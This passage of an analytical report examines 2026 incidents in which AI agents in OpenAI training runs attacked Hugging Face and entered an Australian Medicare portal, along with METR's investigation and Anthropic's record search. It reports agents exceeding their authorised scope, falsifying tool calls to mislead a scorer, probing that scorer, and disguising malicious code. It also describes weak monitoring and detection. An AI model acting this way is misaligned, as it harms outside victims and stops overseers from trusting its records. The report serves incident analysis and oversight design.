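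Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such episodes as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert came 14 days before the break-in. Someone investigated it and reached a conclusion, as the shop's employee did with the two alerts marked "logging fault". An audit package that listed all three episodes on one page might have led a reader to ask why agents kept appearing in places they were not supposed to be.

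OpenAI discovered the attack while investigating a 19 July alert about agents' activity inside its systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with an intrusion it had made public on 16 July, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their separate records. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

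### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

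The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

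On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could show how agents attacked, but revealed little about agents that stayed out of the attack. METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agent had used the message board.

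METR tested the coverage of this material by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity, because many had lost small pieces. This check requires two records of the same events.

METR established from these sources that about 1,200 agents had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The written reasoning also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task, which a list of tool calls could not have shown. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

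The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct those times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR also doesn't know why some events happened, such as many agents stopping at the same moment early on 12 July.

### Records that the agents had altered

The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to mislead it. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsified calls it found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

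The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages, since it saw failed attempts and little motive. If OpenAI had deposited a hash of the board with an outsider every day, as the shop does with its log, investigators could check messages older than the last deposit without relying on METR's judgement.

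Most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the agent's point of view. For example, when one agent disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

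Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. The main counts are probably sound because they rest on repeatable searches, but the accounts of individual agents' goals deserve less confidence.

### Where OpenAI and METR differ

The two reports were both published on 26 August. They are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and its work did not include checking that report's claims.

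OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. When METR had Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, so it remains unclear which motive mattered more.

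OpenAI and METR also differ over the tampering, which matters more to anyone who relies on the records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified tool calls in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received, though METR assumed it had the authoritative version. An audit package should identify which copy of a record is authoritative and who can write to it.

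### Questions outside the agreed scope

METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, how the behaviour arose in training, or what agents did after 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call a few weeks earlier for broader investigations. Investigators would examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months.

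OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the internal model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this probing. METR did not check that finding.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had over 100. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that concern about deterring other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices.

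A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI was the company under investigation and decided what the investigators could examine and publish. But OpenAI invited them back twice when the data they had proved incomplete, and the report would have been much weaker without those visits.

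### Two delays in the Medicare case

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to another, Services Australia, which runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament by a minister on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives the date OpenAI detected the breach.

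| What was happening | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at OpenAI had noticed | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| OpenAI's email lay unread | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The news had not reached the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The first two periods add up to 84 days. In Australian time, the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, so the total is 83. The one-day difference is trivial here, but it could determine whether a company met a 72-hour deadline, so every date in a package needs a time zone.

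Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because OpenAI already had the evidence during the second. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The EU's AI Act, which did not apply here, allows at most 15 days for reporting a serious incident, half the time OpenAI took. OpenAI may have needed part of the month to establish that the agent had reached no patient records, but it could have warned the agency sooner that an agent had been inside the portal.

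The way OpenAI gave notice caused further delay. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where staff found it during a daily check. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The shop could avoid the same mistake by agreeing on a named incident contact with its insurer beforehand.

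### What the Australian records could show

According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything. The company offered to supply supporting evidence.

By 15 September, Services Australia's security team had confirmed that the vulnerability existed, Information Age reports. That made OpenAI's account more credible, but it showed only that somebody could have entered the system. To establish what this agent read, an investigator would compare its transcript with the server's own logs. According to press accounts that Infobae cites, the government believes the agent accessed no personal data, and the data it copied were aggregated.

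At the October hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. If he is right, Services Australia's own monitoring might not have filled the gap left by OpenAI's, and a developer that chose not to report the breach could have kept it hidden.

Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. It was reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

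The week before the hearing, OpenAI put the material for that review at about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) and the cost at more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reports. At that rate, a month of review would cost over $15 million.

The prime minister revealed the breach in late September, and The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported the start of a rapid review on 24 September. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. Infobae notes that the government's statement set no deadline and did not define when a model counts as out of control. Head Topics reports that the agent's actions broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

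The tabled emails and messages show almost to the minute how the officials responded, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's summary for what the agent did. METR's readers at least learned which transcripts the investigators had seen and how much was missing from them.

### Anthropic's search through its own records

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing transcripts it already had. Its first scan found three but missed the January case because it left out one set of transcripts.

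Nobody had given the detector the transcripts from the January case, so a more sensitive detector would not have found it any sooner. Checking against an independent list of every evaluation, such as one from the system that schedules computing time, could have shown that transcripts were missing before the first scan began.

Anthropic then searched far more widely and found nothing else as serious. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the October hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and had found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae. His answer establishes only that nothing came to the company's attention, and four known cases are too few to estimate how many others the search would have caught.

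Nobody noticed the breaches at the time, probably in part because people who believe a test has no connection to the outside world have little reason to look for effects there. A configuration record would have helped only if it listed the settings actually in force, because a copy of the test's design would have repeated the mistake.

Anthropic reviewed only 0.2% of the traffic in which several serious incidents occurred. If that traffic had contained all four breaches, each in a single transcript, a random sample of that size would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

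### The three cases against the contents of a package

None of the developers had prepared an audit package like the one the shop sends its insurer, but the main items in such a package provide a way to compare the cases.

| Item | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and scope | Seven agreed questions, for a period that OpenAI chose | Questions from the government and parliament, after OpenAI's notice | Anthropic's own search for access to outside systems |
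| Configuration | Both models identified, but the main one unavailable for questions | An internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models | Settings that differed from the intended ones |
| Traces | About 1,300 transcripts, which outsiders studied | A summary of the agent's actions, with an offer of evidence | About 141,000 transcripts, then 481 million |
| Alerts and exceptions | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July, after which testing continued | No detection until the review in August | No detection until the company looked back |
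| Gaps | METR listed and estimated them | "No evidence" of access to personal records | One set of transcripts, which the first scan missed |
| Test of the repair | OpenAI replayed the attack with its new monitors | Notice of another intrusion within 48 hours | The wider search found the four known cases again |
| Who answered for the records | OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted | Kwon, before parliament | Orr, before parliament, about Australian sites |

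The Hugging Face column is the strongest, mainly because outsiders could read the traces and publish what was missing from them. Even there, the records were much more useful for answering questions than for prompting anyone to ask them. Connecting OpenAI with the attack required an alert about something else and a victim with good records of its own. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI came across the Medicare breach while reviewing its training runs after that attack. Anthropic's wider search also followed the attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder, the other breaches might have stayed hidden for longer.

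Both companies could review past behaviour only because they had kept their transcripts. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after six months, its October review could have reached back only to April. An operator that keeps transcripts for a short time should therefore search them for newly discovered kinds of misbehaviour before deleting them.

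A small operator's records are easier to search because there are fewer of them. The shop's traces for a quarter take up about 1.4 gigabytes, while OpenAI was reviewing roughly 35 million times as much material. A script can check every entry in the shop's traces in minutes. But a business of that size may never have recorded the agent's inputs or reasoning, which would leave nothing to search. The three cases don't show how many businesses are in that position.

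In all three cases, the developers' own models also did much of the reading. METR used Sol, OpenAI is using its models to help with its review, and Anthropic used Claude to examine its flagged transcripts. People could not have read so much text in the time available. A team that has to work this way could first test the model on planted incidents, including some in which the agent's reasoning contains a plausible excuse.
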